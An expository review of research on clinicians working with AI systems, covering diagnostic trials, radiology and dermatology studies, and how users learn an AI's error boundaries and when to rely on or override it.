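Wang and colleagues got a more precise estimate from two studies that scored diagnosis and management together. Clinicians scored an average of 4.9 percentage points higher with a language model than without one, and the confidence interval for that average ran from 0.7 to 9.1. But they would expect the result of a new study to fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also scored the model alone, clinicians with the model did not consistently outperform it.

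### Physicians and chatbots

Individual trials are more informative when pooled results are this vague. Three papers report scores for clinicians alone, clinicians with AI, and AI alone on the same kinds of cases. The first row below is from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the next two are from *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), and the last two are from *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The final column shows how much of the gap between clinicians alone and AI alone closed when clinicians had the AI's help.

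| Task | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases, ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Written cases, custom chatbot answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Written cases, custom chatbot answers second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Seven types of skin lesion | 69% | 80% | 81% | 92% |
| 128 skin conditions (score out of 4) | 2.83 | 3.08 | 3.6 | 32% |

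The team did not outscore the AI alone in any row, but how much of the AI's advantage the team captured varied greatly.

Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without the chatbot, and both groups could use their normal reference sources. Each physician had one hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they proposed three diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps. Graders scored all of this without knowing which group a physician was in, so the percentages measure the quality of the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

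The chatbot group scored two points higher, with a confidence interval of −4 to +8 points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one.

GPT-4 alone scored 92% across three attempts at each of the six cases, and its lead over physicians without the chatbot was somewhere between 2 and 30 points. Physicians with access to GPT-4 gained almost none of that lead, even though they used the chatbot in all 22 surviving transcripts.

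Goh and colleagues suspected that physicians didn't know how to prompt GPT-4 well. The researchers had refined their own instructions to the model over several rounds and entered each case with the full set of questions, whereas the physicians received no such instructions. Physicians may also have held on to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

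A year later, Everett and colleagues tried to remove the first obstacle. They tested 70 physicians on the same six cases with the same scoring, but built a custom version of GPT-4 that formed its own assessment, set out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticised both. Physicians pasted in the whole case, so they didn't have to decide what to ask. One group of 27 saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and then revised their answers after seeing the AI's. Their first answers provided the score for clinicians alone.

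Both groups did clearly better than clinicians alone, by about 10 and 7 points. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of 89.5%, on the 30 answers the graders scored. Its small lead over the teams could be due to chance. The teams showed augmentation and may have nearly matched the AI, but they did not show complementary performance.

The physicians in the later trial had more experience with language models, and OpenAI may have updated the model between the two trials. Either could account for some of the improvement that Everett and colleagues credit to the custom chatbot, because nobody randomly assigned physicians to the ordinary or the custom version.

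The order of answering had a less visible effect. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. But in the comparison that Amoei and colleagues cite, it listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. Its suggested next steps fully covered the physician's in 52% of cases when it answered second and 24% when it answered first.

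So the instruction to be independent did not work, and the AI's agreement partly reflected what the physician had typed. A physician who treats that agreement as a separate opinion makes the mistake that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. This mistake is hard to notice because the chatbot's agreement looks the same whether or not the physician's input influenced it.

Physicians scored three points higher overall when the AI went first, a difference that could be chance. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, and this difference was statistically significant. The copying may explain this larger difference. Alternatively, physicians may have followed the AI's answer more when they saw it first, and the AI usually did better than they did. When the AI answered second, its help raised physicians' scores on the final diagnosis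 and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

### Skin conditions

Yan and colleagues tested PanDerm, a model trained on more than two million images of skin disease. In one experiment, 41 clinicians classified magnified images of pigmented lesions into seven types, with and without PanDerm's probability for each type. Their accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.80 with PanDerm's help. PanDerm alone scored 0.81, statistically indistinguishable from the assisted clinicians. The least skilled clinicians gained 17 points and the most skilled gained 6.

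In the second, harder experiment, 37 readers, about half of them trained in dermatology, diagnosed ordinary photographs covering 128 skin conditions. Three dermatologists graded each leading diagnosis from 1 (serious mismatch) to 4 (exact match). With PanDerm's help, the readers' average rose from 2.83 to 3.08, but PanDerm alone averaged 3.6. The readers with dermatological training changed their diagnosis in 12.9% of cases after seeing PanDerm's suggestions, compared with 28.6% for the generalists.

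Yan and colleagues think clinicians fell short of the model because they adopted its suggestions selectively. They call this a balanced way to use AI because practitioners keep their autonomy. But selectivity helps only if clinicians select well. This was underreliance, because their final answers were considerably worse than the ones they could have copied from the model.

Using photographs may have made PanDerm look better than it would in a clinic, where a dermatologist can feel the skin, ask how long a rash has been there and look at the rest of the body. If readers were used to having this information, they may have been generally right to distrust a diagnosis from one photograph, even though following PanDerm's diagnoses would have raised their scores in this experiment.

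### Why radiologists gained nothing on average

The studies so far show that clinicians often fail to benefit from good advice, but reveal little about how this happens. To find out, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had learned only from X-rays and had no access to the history.

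Most of the radiologists read different cases under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's output. A further 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it. These designs gave similar results.

Agarwal and colleagues' reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had both the X-ray and the patient's history. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's output with a radiologist's own reading would have scored 0.88, so there was some room for complementary performance, but not much.

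With the AI's help, the radiologists reported probabilities that were 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the reference standard. They also took about 4% longer. Having the clinical history, in contrast, brought their probabilities 4% closer to the standard.

The AI's help had no effect on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. It improved the radiologists' answers when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, but made them worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Extra information should never make answers worse, on average, for someone who weighs it correctly, because they can always disregard it.

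Agarwal and colleagues describe what the radiologists did with the formula

log odds with AI = *w*₁ × log *L* + *w*₂ × log odds without AI.

The odds are the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. *L*, the strength of the AI's evidence, is how many times more likely the AI's output would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. An ideal radiologist would set both weights to 1 and calculate *L* after taking into account what they had already seen in the X-ray. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own opinion, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

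Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why its help did harm, because a radiologist who makes only this mistake still adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. The harm came from radiologists also treating the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%. That raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, so *L* is about 3.9. The radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow on the X-ray and put the probability at 20%. With the estimated weights, the formula raises this to about 30%. But if the AI's estimate was based on the same shadow, it added no new information, and the radiologist's estimate should have stayed at 20%. In most such patients the finding is absent,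 so the higher estimate is further from the truth.

The data fit this account. In about a quarter of the readings, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that the AI would help despite the mistake, and the average distance from the reference standard fell by 0.095, out of a maximum of 1. In 22.5% of readings, they predicted that radiologists would move in the wrong direction, and the distance rose by 0.042. In the remaining half, where the prediction could go either way, it rose by 0.032. Across all readings, these effects almost exactly cancel out.

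Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to hospitals today. The AI dates from 2019, and newer systems may be more accurate or give fewer uncertain results. The reference standard was the opinion of radiologists who had access to the patient's history, which favours human readers over software that was given only the image. Neither feature explains why radiologists misused the information they had. Before starting, they had studied the AI's performance figures and seen fifty examples of its output, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate.

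Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. Even if missing a finding were extremely harmful, radiologists would need to read only about half the cases, mostly unaided. That calculation considers one finding at a time and assumes that radiologists would read their half as they did in the experiment, without wondering why the AI had passed those cases to them.

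### Two large studies with a missing comparison

The strongest evidence that AI helps in routine care comes from breast screening in Sweden. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI. The AI arm had no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI arm, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news service ecancer.

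Most of the studies above used past cases, so participants' answers did not affect any patient's care. This trial followed women who were actually being screened and counted the cancers that screening missed. It shows that one way of using AI in screening, with less reading by radiologists, found more cancers than the usual way.

The trial can't show complementary performance because it had no arm in which the AI decided alone. Its results are compatible with the software alone detecting 75% of cancers with the same number of false alarms, in which case the radiologists added a great deal, or 85%, in which case they harmed patients by overruling it. Any trial without an AI-only arm has the same limitation, unless other evidence shows that clinicians alone outperform the AI alone.

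Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO has the opposite gap. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes the study, published in *Science*, in which the system and generalist physicians had to work through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests instead of reading a finished summary. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

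That is a comparison of AI alone with physicians alone. It shows how far ahead the AI was on these cases, but without scores for physicians who used the AI, it can't show augmentation, let alone complementary performance.

### When the AI alone is far ahead

Because the AI's lead is so large, a physician choosing between their own answer and the AI's has little room for error. If physicians' errors on the hard cases were independent of the AI's, then in 1,000 such cases only the AI would be right in about 531, and only the physician in about 61. A physician who always chose the correct answer when either had it would score 89%, six points more than the AI.

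If physicians kept all 61 of the correct answers that only they had, they could reject at most 61 of the 531 that only the AI had, or 11%, before their wrong overrides outnumbered their right ones. If they kept half of the 61, they could reject at most 6%. In the knee MRI study that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians rejected 84% of the AI's correct answers that differed from their own. Physicians would have fewer than 61 correct answers to contribute if their errors overlapped with the AI's more often than chance predicts, which is likely on hard cases. For the emergency cases, the same calculation gives a higher limit of 22%.

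Two finished answers can also be combined without choosing between them, for example by pooling them statistically, as Zöller and colleagues did. But no method can gain much from the physician's answers if the AI's answers already include nearly everything in them.

Physicians may contribute more in a clinic than in a simulation. In a simulated case, the physician and the AI can obtain the same information, so the physician can contribute only by interpreting it better. In a clinic, someone has to examine the patient, notice that the abdomen is tender in one place and decide that this is worth recording. Goh and colleagues warn that clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in the study's cases, so GPT-4's score did not show that it could gather them. MAI-DxO had to choose its questions and tests, which partly answers this objection, but it questioned a simulation rather than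 a patient. The radiologists in Agarwal's study benefited from a clinical history that the AI lacked, but that advantage may not last, since a language model can read the history too.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a paper on preparing academic research for clinical use, argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, not how well the AI scores alone. Regulators require human oversight, and comparing AI with physicians can encourage the idea that one should replace the other. These are good reasons to always measure how much AI improves physicians' performance, but when the AI alone far outperforms physicians, measuring only that improvement hides how far they remain behind the AI. If physicians who scored 36% alone scored 50% with MAI-DxO, a trial that compared only those two scores would report an impressive 14-point gain but would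 not show that the physicians were still 33 points below MAI-DxO alone.

Physicians could still improve on a much stronger AI in one situation, when its errors are concentrated in a group of patients they can recognise. Suppose that the AI is wrong about 170 of 1,000 patients, and that 85 of those errors are among 100 patients who share some unusual feature, such as a rare combination of medicines. If physicians diagnose 40 of these 100 correctly and the AI only 15, they can take over these patients, leave the other 900 to the AI and raise the total from 830 correct diagnoses to 855. The physicians can be less accurate than the AI overall, and wrong about most of these 100 patients, but they need to know which patients to take over, and they can't work that out from the AI's overall accuracy of 83%.

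## Error boundaries and the mental models users form of them

Bansal and colleagues define an AI's error boundary, the line between its right and wrong answers, as a function

*f*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) → {right, wrong},

where *x* is the case and *h*(*x*) is the AI's answer. It differs from the decision boundary, which separates the X-rays that the AI calls fractured from those it calls normal. Two AIs with the same accuracy can have very different error boundaries.

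The function includes the AI's answer because an AI's reliability can depend on which answer it gives. In the invented fracture example, the software flagged 220 patients and was wrong about 40 of them, or 18%. It cleared 780 and was wrong about 20, or less than 3%. A clinician who knew only these figures would have reason to doubt its flags more than its all-clears.

Clinicians can't look up the error boundary for the patient in front of them, because that would require knowing the correct diagnosis. They rely instead on their mental model of it. In its simplest form this is

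*m*(*x*′) → {right, wrong},

where *x*′ stands for the features the clinician can see, which may not be the ones the AI uses. A more refined mental model could give a probability, such as a 70% chance that the AI is right about this kind of patient, and could take account of the AI's answer and its stated confidence.

### A doctor and a readmission predictor

Bansal and colleagues illustrate both ideas with software that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. A doctor uses the prediction to decide whether to place the patient in an expensive special outpatient programme.

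Suppose the AI advises on 1,000 patients, of whom 300 are older, and 100 of those 300 also have high blood pressure. The AI is wrong about those 100 and right about everyone else. Without the AI, the doctor is right about 80% of any group of patients. The number of correct decisions then depends on which patients the doctor thinks the AI gets wrong.

| Doctor overrides the AI for | Patients | Correct decisions |
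|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 900 |
| Older patients with high blood pressure | 100 | 980 |
| All older patients | 300 | 940 |
| Older men with high blood pressure (half of the 100) | 50 | 940 |

A doctor who distrusts the AI for all older patients has an over-general mental model. They catch all its errors but underrely on it, replacing 200 correct answers with their own judgment, which is wrong 40 times. A doctor who distrusts it only for older men with high blood pressure, perhaps because the first few failures they saw all involved men, has an over-narrow model, which Bansal and colleagues call over-fitted. They overrely on the AI, accepting its wrong answers about 50 women, 40 of whom they would have judged correctly.

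Both doctors still outperform the AI, so a mental model can be useful without being exact. But that depends on the doctor's skill. A doctor who is right only 60% of the time would make 930 correct decisions with the over-narrow model and 880 with the over-general one, which is fewer than the doctor would get by accepting every AI answer.

### What makes an error boundary hard to learn

An error boundary is parsimonious if a user can describe it simply. If the AI fails only for older patients with high blood pressure, the user needs to learn one rule with two features. If it also fails for younger patients with low blood pressure, the user needs a second rule, which can't be inferred from the first.

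Task dimensionality, the number of features that describe each case, also matters, because every added feature gives the user more rules to consider. With three yes-or-no features, there are 12 rules that combine two features. With 20 features, there are 760 such rules and 288,420 possible pairs of those rules. Clinicians would not consider most of these, since medical knowledge makes some explanations far more plausible than others, but a patient's record contains many more than 20 features.

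Stochasticity is how far the errors depart from any rule the user could state. If the readmission software is right about 10% of older patients with high blood pressure, the rule that it errs on these patients is still worth following, but a doctor who sees it get one right may abandon the rule. Bansal and colleagues identify three sources of stochasticity.

A model that fits every past patient perfectly often does badly on new ones, so developers may choose a simpler one and accept some errors near its decision boundary. These errors need not follow any rule that makes sense to a doctor.

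An AI's errors can also look random when it uses features the user cannot see. Suppose the software fails for older patients with high blood pressure only when a kidney test is abnormal, and the test result is not on the doctor's screen. If half of these patients have an abnormal result, the doctor sees the AI fail for about half of them, with no apparent pattern. A doctor who could see the result would find that the AI fails exactly when the test is abnormal.

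The mismatch can also help the doctor. If the software fails for patients who do not take their medicines, its developers may see only scattered errors, but a doctor who has asked patients whether they take their medicines may notice the pattern.

Finally, the outcome may be partly unpredictable. If two patients with identical records leave hospital and only one returns after a fall, the software will have made the same prediction for both. It must be wrong about one of them, and no mental model based on the record could identify which.

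These properties can conflict. Bansal and colleagues point out that making an error boundary simpler may also make it more stochastic.

### An assembly line with an imperfect adviser

To test whether these properties affect real users, Bansal and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used 25 workers for each version of the experiment and paid them an average of $20 an hour.

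The workers played a game in which they judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The objects varied in shape, colour and size. For each one, an AI called Marvin gave a recommendation, which the worker could accept or override by clicking a "compute" button that supplied the right answer. After each object, the worker saw the result and the money earned.

Workers earned 4 cents for accepting Marvin's recommendation when it was right, lost 16 cents for accepting it when it was wrong, and earned nothing for overriding it. The researchers made the penalty larger than the reward to imitate high-stakes decisions. They also generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not get better at inspecting the objects themselves. To earn a high score, workers had to learn when Marvin failed.

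If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting its recommendation earns on average

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents.

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. A worker should therefore accept only when more than 80% sure that Marvin is right.

Bansal and colleagues followed one worker's choices. The AI, Marvin, was wrong about small circles and right about everything else, and each object had three visible features. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began overriding Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones, losing 16 cents each time. The worker later began overriding Marvin on small blue circles too, but then mistakenly accepted a recommendation on a small red one. After that mistake, at about round 45, the worker apparently realised that colour was irrelevant and made the best choice from then on.

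That rule was about as simple as a two-feature rule can be, the feedback was immediate, and Marvin always followed the rule. Even so, the worker's mental model was too narrow for much of the game, and each wrong acceptance cancelled the earnings from four correct ones.

The workers' average earnings moved closer to the best possible over the rounds, so they learned. They scored higher when one rule described Marvin's errors, such as "red squares", than when two did, such as "red squares and small circles". Their scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased.

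One result partly conflicts with the idea that simpler is better. For a given number of visible features, workers scored higher when a single rule combined more features, even though this made the rule longer. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. The number of separate rules may therefore be a greater obstacle than the length of each rule.

### Noisy errors and weak rewards

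The researchers then made Marvin's errors less predictable. In two versions, Marvin was sometimes right about objects that fitted the error rule and always right about the others. In another, it could also be wrong about those other objects. Bansal and colleagues call this a two-sided error boundary. The average earnings below follow from the payment formula.

| Marvin wrong when rule applies | Marvin wrong otherwise | Average for accepting when rule applies | Average for accepting otherwise | Workers making the best choice |
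|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | 1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

Workers coped with exceptions inside the error region, though more exceptions made learning harder. Marvin was right more often in the 70% version, yet fewer than half of the workers trusted it in the rounds when it was right. Their distrust was sensible when the object fitted the rule, because accepting Marvin's answer would have lost them 10 cents on average.

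With two-sided errors, workers barely improved. Bansal and colleagues conclude that workers found the true error boundary difficult to learn, but the payments may explain part of the failure. The best strategy was still to override Marvin when the rule applied and accept otherwise, but accepting earned less. In 100 acceptances outside the error region, a worker would earn 340 cents from Marvin's 85 correct answers and lose 240 cents on the other 15. The average profit was therefore 1 cent per object, compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no errors there.

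It was also hard to discover that accepting Marvin's recommendations could be profitable at all. Outside the error region, Marvin was right 85% of the time, only just above the 80% needed to break even. A worker who kept a perfect count would need about 200 objects from outside the region to be reasonably confident that accepting was worthwhile. Overriding Marvin every time avoided the losses, though it earned nothing.

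The experiment can't distinguish workers who failed to see the pattern from those who saw it and decided that 1 cent wasn't worth the risk. Paying about 7.5 cents for a correct acceptance would have restored the average of 4 cents outside the region without making acceptance profitable inside it. If workers had still stayed near 50%, the noise would have been the more likely cause.

Clinicians may face similar incentives. If accepting a wrong all-clear from the AI could lead to a patient's death, a clinician may check every case even with a fairly accurate idea of where the AI fails. An observer who counted only correct answers would record this as underreliance.

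### How far the game resembles a clinic

Some features of the game made learning easier than it would be in clinical work. Workers learned the outcome immediately after every object, while clinicians often don't get such prompt feedback. Marvin's error boundary stayed the same throughout, whereas updates to medical software can make a user's mental model out of date. Overriding was also free and always gave the right answer. A clinician who knows where the AI fails and overrides it still has to spend time on the case and may get it wrong.

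Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying, which left about 19 in each version. Some of the excluded workers may have tried but failed to learn the error boundary, in which case the results make learning look more common than it was.

Other aspects made the game harder. The workers had no expertise to draw on, and nothing about small circles explained why Marvin should fail on them. A radiologist might guess, before seeing an AI fail, that it will struggle with a bone partly hidden by a metal plate. Marvin also had access to every feature the workers could see, so they couldn't add information it lacked, as a doctor can when they know that a patient skips their medicines.

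*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) suggests that the benefit of an AI assistant depends on the user's expertise. The study used a real task, the online game Stall Catchers, in which players look for blocked blood vessels in images of mouse brains. Players with low expertise improved with the assistant but never matched its accuracy, because they did not know when to reject its advice. Experts remained much more accurate than the AI, but the assistant did not improve their performance. Experts may be better at spotting an AI's errors, but they also have less to gain from its correct answers.

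*Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) treats knowledge of the task as one of three mental models that people need. The other two concern how information is processed and how the human and the AI complement each other. The framework is conceptual, but it helps show where the Marvin experiment fits, since that experiment removed almost all knowledge of the task to study how people learn when an AI errs.

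### Recognising an AI's areas of expertise

Later experiments suggest that people can recognise broad areas in which an AI is strong or weak. In *You Complete Me* (Zhang, Lee and Carter, 2022), participants identified shapes with an assistant whose expertise overlapped with their own to varying degrees. They guessed first, saw the assistant's guess, made a final decision and then learned the answer. Participants could tell where the assistant was an expert and relied on it more as its expertise became more complementary to theirs, which improved their results. Their trust did not always follow the same pattern, which illustrates Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

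Experienced users can do this under pressure too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 skilled quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of the quiz, an AI could answer without consulting its human teammates, and a wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question. The players could mute an AI for the rest of a game if they didn't trust it. They knew nothing about the agents at first, so they had to judge them by their answers.

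Teams muted the AI up to 30% more often on topics where it did worse, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active, and the teams captured 79% of the largest possible gain. But only 9% of their muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, when the AI might already have lost them points. The games had themes, so players hardly had to work out the relevant categories themselves. Small circles were harder to find because nothing marked them as a category.

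Even with clear categories, people's estimates can remain inaccurate. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Two-thirds then saw the true scores. The researchers chose AIs and people with similar accuracy on each topic so that any difference in the estimates would reflect the workers' expectations.

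Workers who received no feedback expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they did themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. Those who received feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. They learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they still underestimated it on its best topics and overestimated it on its worst.

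Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. The workers expected an AI's performance on one topic to predict its performance on others more than a person's would, although the performance of the AIs and people in the experiment varied by about the same amount between topics. If clinicians have the same bias, they may trust software too much to find broken ribs because it is excellent at finding pneumonia. However, the workers received only four sets of feedback on each topic, and more experience might have corrected their estimates.

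### Expecting an AI to find the same things hard

People start out expecting an AI to struggle with the problems that people find difficult, as Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI*. ChatGPT's success on 414 school maths problems had no correlation with how difficult people found them, but participants still expected it to do worse on the harder ones. This effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's performance.

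In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. The problems came from two sets, marked by colour. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

At the end, when the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, only 55% of participants chose the best plan. Another 34% gave the AI every problem, apparently reasoning that anything that beats people at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones. When the researchers presented the same AI as an impersonal "black box", 73% chose the best plan and 15% gave the AI every problem.

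The AI was equally accurate on both sets, so participants had to learn both its error boundary and where people fail. A clinician deciding when to override an AI needs to know both, and the human-like design of chatbots may make the two harder to compare.

It is less clear that surprising errors put people off using an AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

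The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) and errors on hard ones (25 cents). Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar error pattern if it is clear enough. A calculator, for example, is far better than people at arithmetic and useless at conversation, and nobody finds this confusing. But the average bids measure how much people valued the AI overall, so they can't show whether someone who saw it fail on easy diagrams learned to avoid it for those.

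An AI's errors on one task can also change how much people rely on it for another. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 611 participants play a farmer predicting how much water two crops needed. Participants had a helpful rule for one crop but had to work out their own for the other, and could leave either prediction to an AI.

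When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, participants used it less for the easier one, even though its predictions for that crop were the best possible. Errors on the easier crop did not have the same effect, and could make participants more willing to use the AI for the harder one, perhaps because it now seemed like a specialist. In both cases, participants let the AI's performance on one task influence their judgment of it on an unrelated one. A radiologist who sees an AI miss several rare diseases might similarly stop using its good advice on common ones.

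These experiments vary the number, difficulty or subject of an AI's errors, but few vary how easily a user could describe the errors. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors study of error patterns and mental models, notes that little earlier research had compared error patterns.

### Whether real AI errors follow simple rules

A user can learn an error boundary only if there is a pattern to find. Marvin's errors followed a rule because Bansal and colleagues designed them that way. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for patterns in the errors of real language models, using two measures for any group of cases:

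coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group.

In the invented fracture example, the software missed 20 fractures, and 16 of them were among the 40 fractures in patients with fragile bones. This group therefore covers 80% of the missed fractures, and its error ratio is 0.67 (16 missed ÷ 24 detected). A clinician who remembered this one group would know where to look for most of the missed fractures. High coverage by a single group corresponds roughly to parsimony, and a high error ratio to low stochasticity within the group.

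Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong on at least a third of attempts. Two subjects met this standard when GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, answered exam questions about health. They accounted for 36.7% of its errors, so a user who learned both would still have no warning for most of its mistakes.

On school maths problems, five skills met the standard for GPT-3.5-turbo and covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill met it, covering 11.2% of errors. This could mean that better models make fewer errors that users can learn to expect, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also grouped the problems by existing labels, so they could have missed patterns that cut across them.

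The standard also allows much noisier patterns than those in Marvin's game. Even in the 70% version, Marvin's error ratio when the rule applied was 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. At a ratio of 0.5, the AI is right twice as often as it is wrong on the cases the pattern covers, so a user will often see it get a case right despite the warning.

People who know a rule can still apply it to the wrong cases. Stringham and colleagues gave 20 participants, mostly doctoral students and their friends, written descriptions of a language model's strengths and weaknesses. Afterwards, 18 of them were better at predicting when it would fail. But on questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because participants matched the questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. Similarly, clinicians who know that an AI struggles with "complex fractures" still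 have to judge whether a particular fracture counts as complex.

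## Why a more accurate AI can make a worse team

A hospital choosing between two AIs may do better with the less accurate one if its clinicians can tell when that AI fails.

### Two AIs and one clinician

Suppose a clinician working alone correctly diagnoses 850 of 1,000 patients. AI A correctly diagnoses 900, and nothing about the patients or the AI's answers indicates which 100 it gets wrong. Overriding it replaces an answer that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 85% of the time. Disagreeing with the AI is also a poor reason to override it, because if the two err independently, the AI alone is right for 135 patients and the clinician alone for 85. The clinician therefore does best by accepting every AI answer, which gives the team an accuracy of 90%.

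AI B is right about 880 patients and wrong about the other 120, who all have a metal implant that the clinician can see. The clinician accepts AI B's answers for everyone else and diagnoses these 120 alone, getting 102 right. The team scores 98.2%, eight points better than the team with AI A, even though AI B is two points less accurate than AI A.

The example assumes that AI B has an ideal error boundary, one that is simple to describe and separates its errors from its correct answers without exception. It also assumes that the clinician spots every implant, is as accurate with these patients as with others, and never doubts AI B on patients without implants. The table relaxes one assumption at a time.

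| What changes | Team with AI B | AI B's team falls behind AI A's when |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician is right about half of the implant patients | 94.0% | the clinician is right about fewer than 17% of them |
| Clinician spots half of the implants | 93.1% | the clinician spots fewer than 20% |
| Clinician also overrides AI B for 200 other patients | 95.2% | the clinician overrides it for more than 546 others |
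| Half of AI B's 120 errors fall on other patients | 92.2% | more than 68% of its errors do |

AI B still leads after any one of these changes, but not after several at once. If the clinician spots half of the implants and is right about half of those patients, and half of AI B's errors occur in patients without implants, the team scores only 88%. A clinician who has never noticed AI B's problem with implants also scores 88%, so AI B is the better choice only for a clinician who knows about the problem.

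AI A's team can also improve if clinicians know which of their own answers to trust. Suppose the clinician is 99% accurate for 300 patients with unmistakable signs and 79% accurate for the rest, which is still 85% overall. If the clinician decides those 300 cases alone and accepts AI A's answers for the others, the team's accuracy is 92.7%.

### Training an AI for the team

Developers usually train an AI to be accurate by itself. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, trained models for the team's score instead. They assumed a user who accepts the AI's advice when it is confident and otherwise ignores it and works alone. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *b* points, and working alone costs *c* points of effort. If the AI's confidence is *p* and the user is right with probability *a*, the expected scores are

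accept: *p* − *b*(1 − *p*)

work alone: *a* − *b*(1 − *a*) − *c*.

The user should therefore accept when *p* is at least *a* − *c*/(1 + *b*). In the main experiments, the user was never wrong (*a* = 1), a mistake lost 1 point (*b* = 1) and working alone lost half a point (*c* = 0.5), so the threshold was 75%.

Ordinary training rewards any improvement in the AI's probabilities, such as raising its confidence in a correct answer from 55% to 65%, even though this user would ignore the answer either way. Training for the team doesn't reward that change, because when the AI's confidence is below 75%, the score depends only on the user. This training can therefore reduce accuracy on cases the user will decide anyway to get more correct, confident answers on the rest. This helps when the model is too simple to do well on every case.

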